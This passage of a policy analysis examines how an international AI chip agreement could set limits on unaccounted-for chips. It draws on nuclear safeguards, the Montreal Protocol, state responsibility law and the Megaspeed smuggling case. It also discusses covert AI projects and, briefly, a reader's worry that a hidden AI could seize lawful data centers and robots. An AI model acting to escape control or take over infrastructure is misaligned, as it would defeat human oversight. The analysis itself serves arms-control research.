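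The flat limit fails for the small country at the bottom of the table, which could hide every chip it has. Negotiators could fix this by applying the flat limit or 1% of the country's stock, whichever is lower. A country could also evade a flat limit by spreading hidden chips across other countries, just as it could evade a site limit by spreading them across sites. If a large country persuaded 99 others to hide 5,000 chips each on its behalf and hid 5,000 itself, it would control 500,000 hidden chips without any country exceeding its limit.

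### Large stocks and false alarms

Suppose inspectors could measure each country's balance with a standard deviation of 0.1% of its stock, far more precisely than anyone can today. For the United States, that is 36,000 chips, so even if it were honest, it would exceed a flat limit of 5,000 in about 45% of counts. With annual counts, it would almost certainly be falsely accused at least once in a decade. If China were honest, it would exceed the limit in 16% of counts, and the middling country would practically never do so. To make false alarms for the United States as rare as in the earlier example of 10,000 sites, the standard deviation could be no more than about one chip in 23,000.

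A limit of 1% of the stock avoids this, because it is ten standard deviations for every country. Outside estimates do have errors that grow with the stock. Epoch AI estimates who owns Nvidia's chips by taking the company's disclosure that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data center revenue, then dividing that revenue among them using analysts' estimates. A 5% error in a customer's share therefore amounts to more chips every year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's own TPUs at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million, and the width of that range is 280 times the flat limit.

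Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, and inspectors with access to its records could account for nearly all of it in one audit. China has far fewer chips, but they are harder to count because smuggled chips make up roughly a third of its total, by Epoch AI's median estimate. The counting error depends at least as much on how the chips were bought as on how many there are. A limit proportional to stock would therefore be too generous to a large country with good records and too strict for a smaller one with bad records.

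If errors are independent, as in the example of 10,000 sites, a country with 100 times as many chips would be justified in having a limit only ten times as high. If the mid-sized country's limit stays at 5,000 missing chips, this square-root rule sets limits of about 42,000 for the United States, 16,000 for China and 500 for the small country. The rule doesn't hold if the records share a mistake, because their errors are then no longer independent.

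### What nuclear inspectors do at a very large plant

Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho raises the same problem with plutonium. The plant is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent reactor fuel a year, containing about 8 tonnes of plutonium. One percent of that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, and 1% is roughly the measurement error that the IAEA expects at such plants. If inspectors wanted a 95% chance of detecting a loss and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the smallest loss they could detect from a yearly balance would be

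3.3 × 80 kg = 264 kg,

enough for 33 bombs by the IAEA's measure.

The IAEA did not respond by giving Japan a larger significant quantity. It added other checks to the yearly balance:

- Inspectors draw up interim balances about once a month while the plant is running. A month's plutonium is about 670 kg, so the error falls to 6.7 kg and the smallest detectable loss to about 22 kg.
- Instruments track the level and density of the liquid in the tanks, so a sudden removal should show up within hours or days.
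- Cameras, seals and radiation detectors watch the routes by which plutonium could leave.
- Inspectors checked the design and the pipework during construction, and a laboratory at the plant analyses samples without the delay of sending them abroad.
- The plant mixes its plutonium with uranium before storing it, so anyone who stole the product would have to separate the two again.

Even with these measures, a loss of 22 kg is almost three significant quantities, and someone who took 1 kg a month would be hard to catch by measurement alone. But the plant's size leads to more inspection rather than a larger permitted loss. An agreement on chips could likewise keep one limit for everyone and require countries with more chips to accept more frequent counts, seals on server racks and access to company records.

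### What the missing chips could do

A hidden chip is as useful to a large country as to a small one. Under the MIRI draft's assumptions, and with no pooling loss, the 360,000 missing chips allowed the United States under the 1% rule would take about 46 minutes to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP. The 5,000 chips allowed under the flat limit would take 2.3 days, and the small country's 50 chips would take nearly eight months. The countries with the most chips also tend to have the most experienced engineers, so a proportional limit allows the largest secret reserves in the countries best able to use them.

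The 1% rule also rewards growth, because a country that buys and declares a million more chips may then lose track of another 10,000. A government planning to cheat could build data centers partly to raise its allowance. Limits based on population are harder to manipulate, but population has little to do with counting errors or the danger from missing chips.

Supporters of a proportional limit can reply that a rule that the largest member breaks every other year won't last. Inspectors who keep receiving false alarms will start to ignore them, and the United States would probably refuse to sign. Negotiators could meet this objection by setting two limits. A flat limit would determine when inspectors have to investigate further, and a larger, country-specific limit would determine when a shortage counts as a breach. A shortage of 20,000 chips in the United States would then lead to more inspections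 but not to an accusation of a breach.

### How other agreements have divided limits among countries

The Diffusion Rule's caps did not vary with a country's size. India and Malta each had the standard allowance of about 50,000 H100s, or one for every 29,000 Indians and one for every 11 or 12 Maltese. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains that the United States restricted chips worldwide and then offered exemptions, which gave it leverage to make data center companies report where their chips were.

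The 2026 rule limits chip sales to China to a share of American purchases rather than a share of China's stock. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that half of American sales would come to about 890,000 chips. The limit therefore depends on business decisions unrelated to China, and it stops rising if American customers stop buying the H200. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, notes that Nvidia reportedly moved production capacity from the H200 to newer chips to meet American demand.

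The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, based one of its limits on population. Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kg of the main chemicals per person each year could delay their cuts by ten years. The protocol calculates consumption as production plus imports minus exports, much as inspectors would calculate a balance of chips, and weights each chemical by the damage it does. For China, which had about 1.1 billion people at the time, 0.3 kg per person came to 330,000 tonnes, roughly a quarter of world consumption. The countries that negotiated the protocol later tightened the rule by setting each developing country's starting point for cuts at the lower of 0.3 kg per person and its average consumption in 1995 to 1997.

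The per-person limit was meant to be fair to poor countries, which had caused little of the damage and wanted refrigerators too. Fairness is a good argument for giving them a share of the world's lawful chips, but it doesn't apply to missing chips, because an honest country gains nothing from a chip it can't find.

At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921 and 1922, five powers negotiated ratios instead of using a formula. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of battleships and similar large warships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan had asked for 70% of the American total and accepted 60%, partly because American codebreakers had read its instructions and knew how low a ratio it would accept. Many Japanese officers resented the lower ratio. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

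A ratio between America and China could cause similar resentment. Some commentators expect China to accept equality in AI but not an agreement that makes American superiority permanent. A flat limit on missing chips would avoid ranking the two countries, even if their lawful stocks are very unequal.

The naval treaty also shows what happens when a limit applies only to each unit. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit the number of cruisers. The powers responded by building cruisers close to the maximum size, and Britain, the United States and Japan did not agree on limits on total cruiser tonnage until 1930.

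### The share that matters in Plan A

All these precedents limited things that countries owned openly. For hidden chips, the most detailed argument that shares matter comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. It recommends a strategy called Plan A, in which the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and put them all in data centers that both sides can audit. AI development continues there, slowly and in the open, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

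In one branch of the AI Futures Project's scenario, China cheats with a covert project that has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research, so the covert project has 0.25% of the world's computing power, or 0.5% of the amount used for research. The AI Futures Project considers computing power a main driver of AI progress, so it expects the covert project to fall far behind. It estimates a less than 10% chance that the covert project stays hidden and progresses fast enough to win.

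Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, reports the project's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and says the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without leaving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents before allowing for detection, three times the number in the branch where China cheats. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, estimates that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centers that governments could declare.

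These percentages give very different numbers of chips depending on whose stock they refer to. If the world stock is 200 million chips, 1.5% is 3 million. Astral Codex Ten also applies the figure to China's own chips, and if China still had about 10% of the world's stock, 1.5% of that would be 300,000.

Plan A's argument concerns the share of the world's chips, so it doesn't support giving larger countries larger allowances. If 0.25% of the world stock is too little to win with, that is true whoever holds it. The resulting limit is the same for every country but rises as the world stock grows:

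T = 0.25% × world stock.

With today's 50 million H100-equivalents, that is 125,000 chips per country, 25 times the flat limit in the earlier examples.

Several readers doubted that so small a share is safe. One asked why a covert project would need over ten years when the pause begins about a year before superintelligence, particularly since Plan A requires companies to publish their research. A member of the project replied that the covert team would have far too few chips, and that Plan A slows research on algorithms partly to limit what such a team can learn from others. Another reader said China might want to cheat even with a small chance of winning, because the deal would slow America down in the meantime. A third worried that a hidden AI could seize some of the lawful data centers and robots, in which case a larger lawful stock would give it more to take.

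The comparison also depends on whether the lawful chips stay in use. If the world stock doubled every year, 500,000 hidden chips would fall from 0.25% of it to 0.03% in three years. But if the deal collapses, Kokotajlo wants governments to destroy the data centers built after it was made, so that nobody can race ahead with them. Hidden chips would matter most at that point, and they would regain most of their original share.

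### If most AI chips are switched off

The share argument is much weaker if governments stop AI development. A reader of the scenario proposed destroying many existing chips and the factories and machines that make new ones. A member of the AI Futures Project answered that 100,000 hidden chips would give little advantage under Plan A but might give a larger one under a shutdown. By 2040, a secret team could have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research, with no lawful project ahead of it.

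| Lawful AI chips in use | 100,000 hidden chips as a share of them |
|---|---|
| 200 million | 0.05% |
| 1 million | 10% |
| None | No lawful competitor |

Under the MIRI draft's assumptions, 100,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, 3,000 times the draft's ceiling for a training run. Many lawful chips would still run existing models, but their owners could not use them to train stronger ones, so these chips would do little to keep a covert project from getting ahead. For such an agreement, a fixed number of missing chips is a better limit than a percentage.

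The reader was less worried about covert projects. The reader thought governments willing to destroy their own chip industry would probably be too afraid of AI to cheat, and that spies would have a better than 70% chance of discovering anyone who did. A hidden AI would also have few robots or other computers to take over, and anything it built would be conspicuous. The reader also understood that most chips fail after about five years. If a fifth of them failed each year and nobody could make replacements, a hidden stock of 100,000 would shrink to about 33,000 after five years and 11,000 after ten. Under MIRI's assumptions, even 11,000 chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about a day.

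## Who answers for chips held by companies and criminals

The formulas in the last section count every chip missing from a country against its government. But companies own most AI chips, and a smuggler unknown to the government may have a missing one. International law does not normally treat private hoarding as an act of the state. It does require governments to try to prevent some private acts, and a treaty can go further by holding a government to a limit on missing chips whether or not it is at fault.

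### When a private act counts as the state's

The general rules are in *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts apply many of them as customary law. A state breaks international law if an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The table applies the rules on attribution to a secret store of chips.

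| Who hides the chips | Is it the state's act? | Article |
|---|---|---|
| A ministry, the army or a regional government | Yes, even if officials exceed their orders | 4 and 7 |
| A company using governmental powers that the law gives it | Yes | 5 |
| A company or gang acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control | Yes | 8 |
| A private group whose conduct the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own | Yes, as far as the state adopts it | 11 |
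| Any other company or person | Normally no | |

State-owned companies often belong in the last row. The International Law Commission (2001) explains in its commentary on the articles that a state does not answer for a company's conduct merely because it set up or owns the company.

The standard for control is also high. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States. The evidence did not show that American officials had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. By that standard, a government that gives a company cheap loans and electricity is not responsible if the company hides chips. Inspectors would need evidence that officials directed or controlled the hiding.

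More rarely, a state becomes responsible for private conduct by adopting it. When militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the ICJ held that the initial attack was not Iran's act, but that the continuing occupation became one because Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it and the authorities decided to keep it going. A government that discovered 2,000 hidden chips and secretly kept them running for itself would be in a similar position, but one whose police merely failed to find them would not.

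Negotiators can depart from these rules because Article 55 lets a treaty's own rules override the general ones. An agreement could have each state promise that no more than 5,000 chips will be missing. A state with 6,000 missing would then have broken its promise, and inspectors would not need to attribute any smuggler's act to it.

### What a government should have known

Without such a promise, a state can still be responsible for failing to stop private acts. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The ICJ held Albania responsible in 1949, finding that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge and that Albania had warned no one. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and experts who visited the coast concluded that its lookouts would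 have noticed the minelaying.

The court did not assume that a state knows, or should know, everything that happens on its territory. But a foreign government usually can't investigate there, so the court allowed it to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence.

For chips, this reasoning works best at large sites. A government whose own power company connected a cluster of 10,000 H100s could hardly claim ignorance. But if 1,000 different owners each had a site with 16 H100s, a government could honestly overlook all 16,000 chips.

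In its 2007 judgment on the genocide at Srebrenica, the ICJ explained how hard a state has to try. The court did not attribute the killings to Serbia, but it found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent them under the Genocide Convention. The duty began when Serbia learned, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. Serbia then had to use all means reasonably available to it, which the court judged by Serbia's capacity to influence the killers. That capacity depended on Serbia's distance from the events and its links with the people involved. Serbia could not argue in its defence that its efforts would have failed anyway.

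The court limited this reasoning to the Genocide Convention, so an agreement on chips would need its own wording. If negotiators copied the standard, the agreement would require more of the United States, which can demand Nvidia's sales records, than of a country with a few customs officers. But such a duty may give the injured side little. Bosnia received no financial compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide, because it had not shown that Serbian efforts would have stopped it.

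### Treaties that reach private people

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention is more specific. Each member country must make it a crime for people and companies on its territory to do anything the treaty forbids the country itself to do. The laws must also cover its citizens abroad, and members must give each other legal assistance. If Singapore and Malaysia had joined a chip agreement with the same clause, a Singaporean who ran a secret cluster in Malaysia would be committing a crime in both countries.

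A treaty binds only the countries that join it, but UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, binds every UN member. It requires countries to outlaw the making, acquisition or possession of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons by "non-State actors", meaning people or groups without a state's lawful authority. Countries must also account for related materials, guard them, and control their export, transit and financing. The resolution leaves governments to decide which measures are "appropriate" and "effective", and sets no numerical limit on how much material may go unaccounted for. The committee that oversees it mostly reviews governments' reports and has no inspectors of its own.

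A similar resolution could extend an agreement on chips to countries that refused to sign it. China and the United States can each veto resolutions, so both would have to support it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also covers weapons that are found later. Builders and farmers in Belgium and France still dig up gas shells from the First World War. A country that discovers old chemical weapons has 180 days to report them and must then dispose of them, but not having known about them doesn't in itself break the treaty. If another country abandoned the weapons there, as Japan did in China, that country must pay to destroy them. The treaty separates the duty to report from the duty to pay, which would be useful when one country's smugglers leave chips in another.

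The 180-day deadline would be too long for chips. Old shells mostly lie in the ground, but 5,000 H100s left running for 180 days could perform almost 8 × 10^25 FLOP under the MIRI draft's assumptions. That is nearly 80 times the draft's ceiling for a training run. Police would have to switch the chips off when they found them and report them within days.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the Khan network

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, bought chemicals through front companies and built a sarin plant near Mount Fuji. It released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing about 20 people in all. Nobody has shown that the Japanese government directed the group, so the attacks were not Japan's acts.

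Due diligence is harder to judge. The police at first suspected a local resident of the Matsumoto attack. Later in 1994 they found traces of a sarin by-product in soil near Aum's plant, but they did not raid the group's buildings until two days after the subway attack. A court could reasonably have said that, after the soil tests, Japan should have known of a serious risk. The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, and Japan passed a law against making sarin only after the subway attack.

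A national total would not have exposed Aum. Its largest batch of sarin was about 30 kg, or 3% of the one tonne that the Convention later allowed each country for peaceful purposes. A criminal group with 150 H100s would use only 3% of a national tolerance of 5,000. Catching such a group would depend on criminal law, informants and sellers who notice suspicious buyers.

The Khan network raises the opposite problem, because its leader worked for a state. Abdul Qadeer Khan ran the laboratory that enriched uranium for Pakistan's nuclear weapons. From the late 1980s to 2003, he and his associates supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya with designs or equipment for enriching uranium. In February 2004 Khan confessed on television and said he had acted without the government's approval. President Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and Pakistan did not let foreign investigators question him.

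Under Article 7, Pakistan would be responsible if Khan had acted in his official capacity, even against orders, but not if he had run a private business. Khan used his official position and his laboratory's technology, which supports the view that he acted in his official capacity. The pardon is weaker evidence, since a government can forgive an act without adopting it. Outsiders could not settle the question while Pakistan controlled access to the main witness. A government accused of hiding chips through a friendly company could also protect itself by controlling access to witnesses.

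The network also divided its work so that most governments saw only one part of it. A Malaysian factory made centrifuge components and said it believed they were for the oil and gas industry. Traders shipped the components through Dubai to Libya until October 2003, when Western governments had a ship carrying some of them diverted to Italy. The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 less than three months after Khan's confession. Malaysia later passed the Strategic Trade Act 2010, partly to carry out the resolution, and now uses the law to control AI chips.

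### Megaspeed's missing chips

These duties overlap in the case of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company with about 50,000 processors unaccounted for. US officials suspect it diverted chips to China. The company says it obeys US export controls.

According to a joint statement by the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department, American officials began investigating in 2024 and requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 they inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police, and Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list. But *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Malaysian trade records show another 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips arriving for Megaspeed in November 2025. These chips are more than twice as fast as an H100, so the shipments came to roughly 40,000 H100-equivalents.

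Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had told American officials that its hardware partners sold Megaspeed 50,000 fewer chips than they had. If these are the same 50,000 chips that inspectors could not find, Nvidia's count would have matched the 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, leaving no apparent gap. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. A seller's inspection is therefore a poor substitute for an independent one.

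Four countries had some connection with the missing chips.

| Country | Connection | What its government did or could check |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Home of Nvidia | Investigated from 2024 and could demand sales records |
| Singapore | Home of Megaspeed | Joined the 2025 inspection |
| Malaysia | Imported and housed chips | Had customs records and could visit data centers |
| China | Suspected destination | Could look for the chips among Chinese dealers |

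None of the four clearly had a duty to find all the chips. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that Singapore is investigating only whether Megaspeed broke Singaporean law. Singapore's police questioned the company's former chief executive and released her because they found no basis for prosecution. Epoch AI notes that selling US-restricted chips isn't illegal in China.

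Since April 2025, Malaysian police had been investigating American claims about smuggling through the country, according to AsiaOne's *A secret transit hub for Nvidia AI chips?* (2026). Malaysia has required a permit since July 2025 to export powerful American AI chips or move them through the country. Importing AI chips still requires no permit, according to Tan's *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (2026). The trade ministry visits data centers that house the chips of Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, but it says these visits are routine and do not clear anyone of wrongdoing.

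Under the Corfu Channel standard, Malaysia had reason to look more closely at Megaspeed after April 2025. Malaysia had customs records of the November shipments, but the imports were lawful, so the records alone did not show a violation. The American government had suspected Megaspeed for longer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about the company, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026).

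The Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the official reason, a "significant risk" of diversion, and notes that the rule doesn't say a diversion occurred. Megaspeed has announced an audit of its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

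### Which country's total the chips belong to

If all four countries counted the missing chips, the same loss would appear four times. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement avoids this for nuclear material by making the exporting country responsible until the importing country takes over, which happens at the latest when the material arrives. A country that the material only passes through is not responsible for it.

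Under the same rule, chips would count toward the American total until they reached Malaysia and toward the Malaysian total after that. If they left for China without a record, they would stay on Malaysia's total until inspectors found them or China confirmed receiving them. Because of a foreign company, Malaysia would have about 111,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for, 22 times the tolerance of 5,000, even if all the chips were in China.

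Charging the chips to Malaysia seems harsh, but it was the last country that could have stopped them from leaving. The rule would give it a strong reason to require import records and check exports. Charging Singapore instead would put the burden on a government that could question the company's managers but not enter its Malaysian data centers. Transit countries would have no chips added to their totals, but they could still have a duty to control shipments, as under Resolution 1540.

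Remote use complicates this division. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia, so the chips count toward Malaysia's total even though someone in China decides what they compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US export rule from November, bases its licence requirement on who uses the chips. It requires a licence for chips going to any data center that will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. A data center that takes on such customers later also needs a licence.

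An international agreement could count rented chips only in the host country's total, to avoid counting them twice, and separately record how much remote computing each country's companies use. That record would matter if a government used a cloud customer as a front, because Article 8 would make the government responsible for the customer's training run wherever the chips were.

### Three rules for counting private chips

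Negotiators could count every undeclared or missing chip against the country where it was last known to be, count only those with a proven link to the government, or count all except those the government finds and reports. To see the difference, suppose a country's records already show 4,000 chips missing, and its police then discover another 3,000 that smugglers brought in without an import record.

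| Rule | Total if the government reports the discovery | If it stays silent and nobody finds out | If it stays silent and inspectors find the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every chip | 7,000 | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| Count only chips linked to the state | 0 without proof of a link | 0 | 0 without proof of a link |
| Excuse chips found and reported | 4,000 | 4,000 | 7,000 |

With a tolerance of 5,000, the first rule would penalize the government because its own police found the 3,000 chips. If those chips were already among the ones missing from the records, finding them would instead help the government by cutting the total from 4,000 to 1,000. A government can't know before a search which kind it will find, so it might search the warehouses of registered importers and avoid looking for smugglers. One offender could also put a country over its limit. Prosecutors have charged a Chinese national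 over 917 smuggled servers, which would contain about 7,300 chips if each had eight.

Counting only state-linked chips avoids blaming honest governments for chips that others hide, but it makes a national limit almost useless. Inspectors can't show that a missing chip belongs to a state proxy when they don't know who has it. A government could encourage 50 friendly companies to hide 1,000 chips each and give no written orders. Even if inspectors found all 50,000, they would have to prove that the government directed or controlled the companies. Making the government prove that it didn't would help with chips that inspectors have found, but a government can't prove who holds chips that it can't find.

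Excusing chips that governments find and report gives them a better reason to look. A government that cares only about the penalty will report a discovery if

r < q × P,

where r is the penalty for chips it reports, P the penalty if inspectors find them first, and q the chance that they do. If q is a quarter, in line with Epoch AI's assumption about smuggling, reporting pays only when the penalty for it is less than a quarter of the usual one. When every chip counts, r equals P, and reporting never pays unless discovery is certain.

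The excuse also creates an opportunity to cheat. A government could hide 3,000 chips, use them for a year, and claim to have just found them when an informant came forward. Seizing a gas shell removes the danger, but seizing chips does not remove a model already trained on them, and the model is easy to copy. The excuse should therefore apply only if the government reports the chips before inspectors ask about them, hands them over for monitoring, and lets inspectors examine what they computed. Repeated discoveries connected with the same officials or companies should lead to an investigation rather than another excuse.

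Political pressure can also discourage reporting. Under the American rule, the United States can impose trade restrictions on countries that it alone judges to "tolerate evasion". *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that bankers halted about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers after the Megaspeed allegations. A government that expects such losses might keep quiet even if a treaty promised not to penalise it.

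### What counts as a reasonable effort

The MIRI draft strictly requires monitoring of the larger clusters, although private owners may keep their chips. It requires only "reasonable effort" to watch chip sales and detect new clusters. According to the notes on Article V at If Anyone Builds It, this weaker requirement is meant to address private citizens who might assemble a cluster from loose chips.

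This is a duty of due diligence, like those in the Corfu Channel and Srebrenica cases, and it doesn't limit the number of missing chips. Two countries could make the same reasonable effort and end up with 100 and 50,000 chips missing, and neither would be in breach. The draft also doesn't define how much effort is reasonable. The notes suggest tools such as compulsory reporting of clusters, distributors' sales and financial records, and interviews with technicians who build data centers. Negotiators could make these minimum duties and require more of governments with larger chip industries.

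A national tolerance could supply the missing number without making governments responsible for every criminal. If more than 5,000 chips were unaccounted for, the government would have to investigate and accept foreign inspectors, whoever owned the chips. It would be in breach if it refused, had directed the hiding, or had neglected its minimum duties. Malaysia would be judged on what it did after April 2025 and whether it had the staff and legal powers to do more. The 50,000 chips would count toward its total even if it was not at fault, because a secret training run would be just as dangerous.

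Inspectors would still need their own sources of information. The notes say that foreign oversight of domestic searches may not be enough if a government deliberately undermines the searches, and suggest intelligence gathering and challenge inspections as further checks. They also consider staged deadlines, with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents declared in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty. That would give governments time to build search capacity before they had to answer for small sites, but anyone with a small site could use that time to move the chips.
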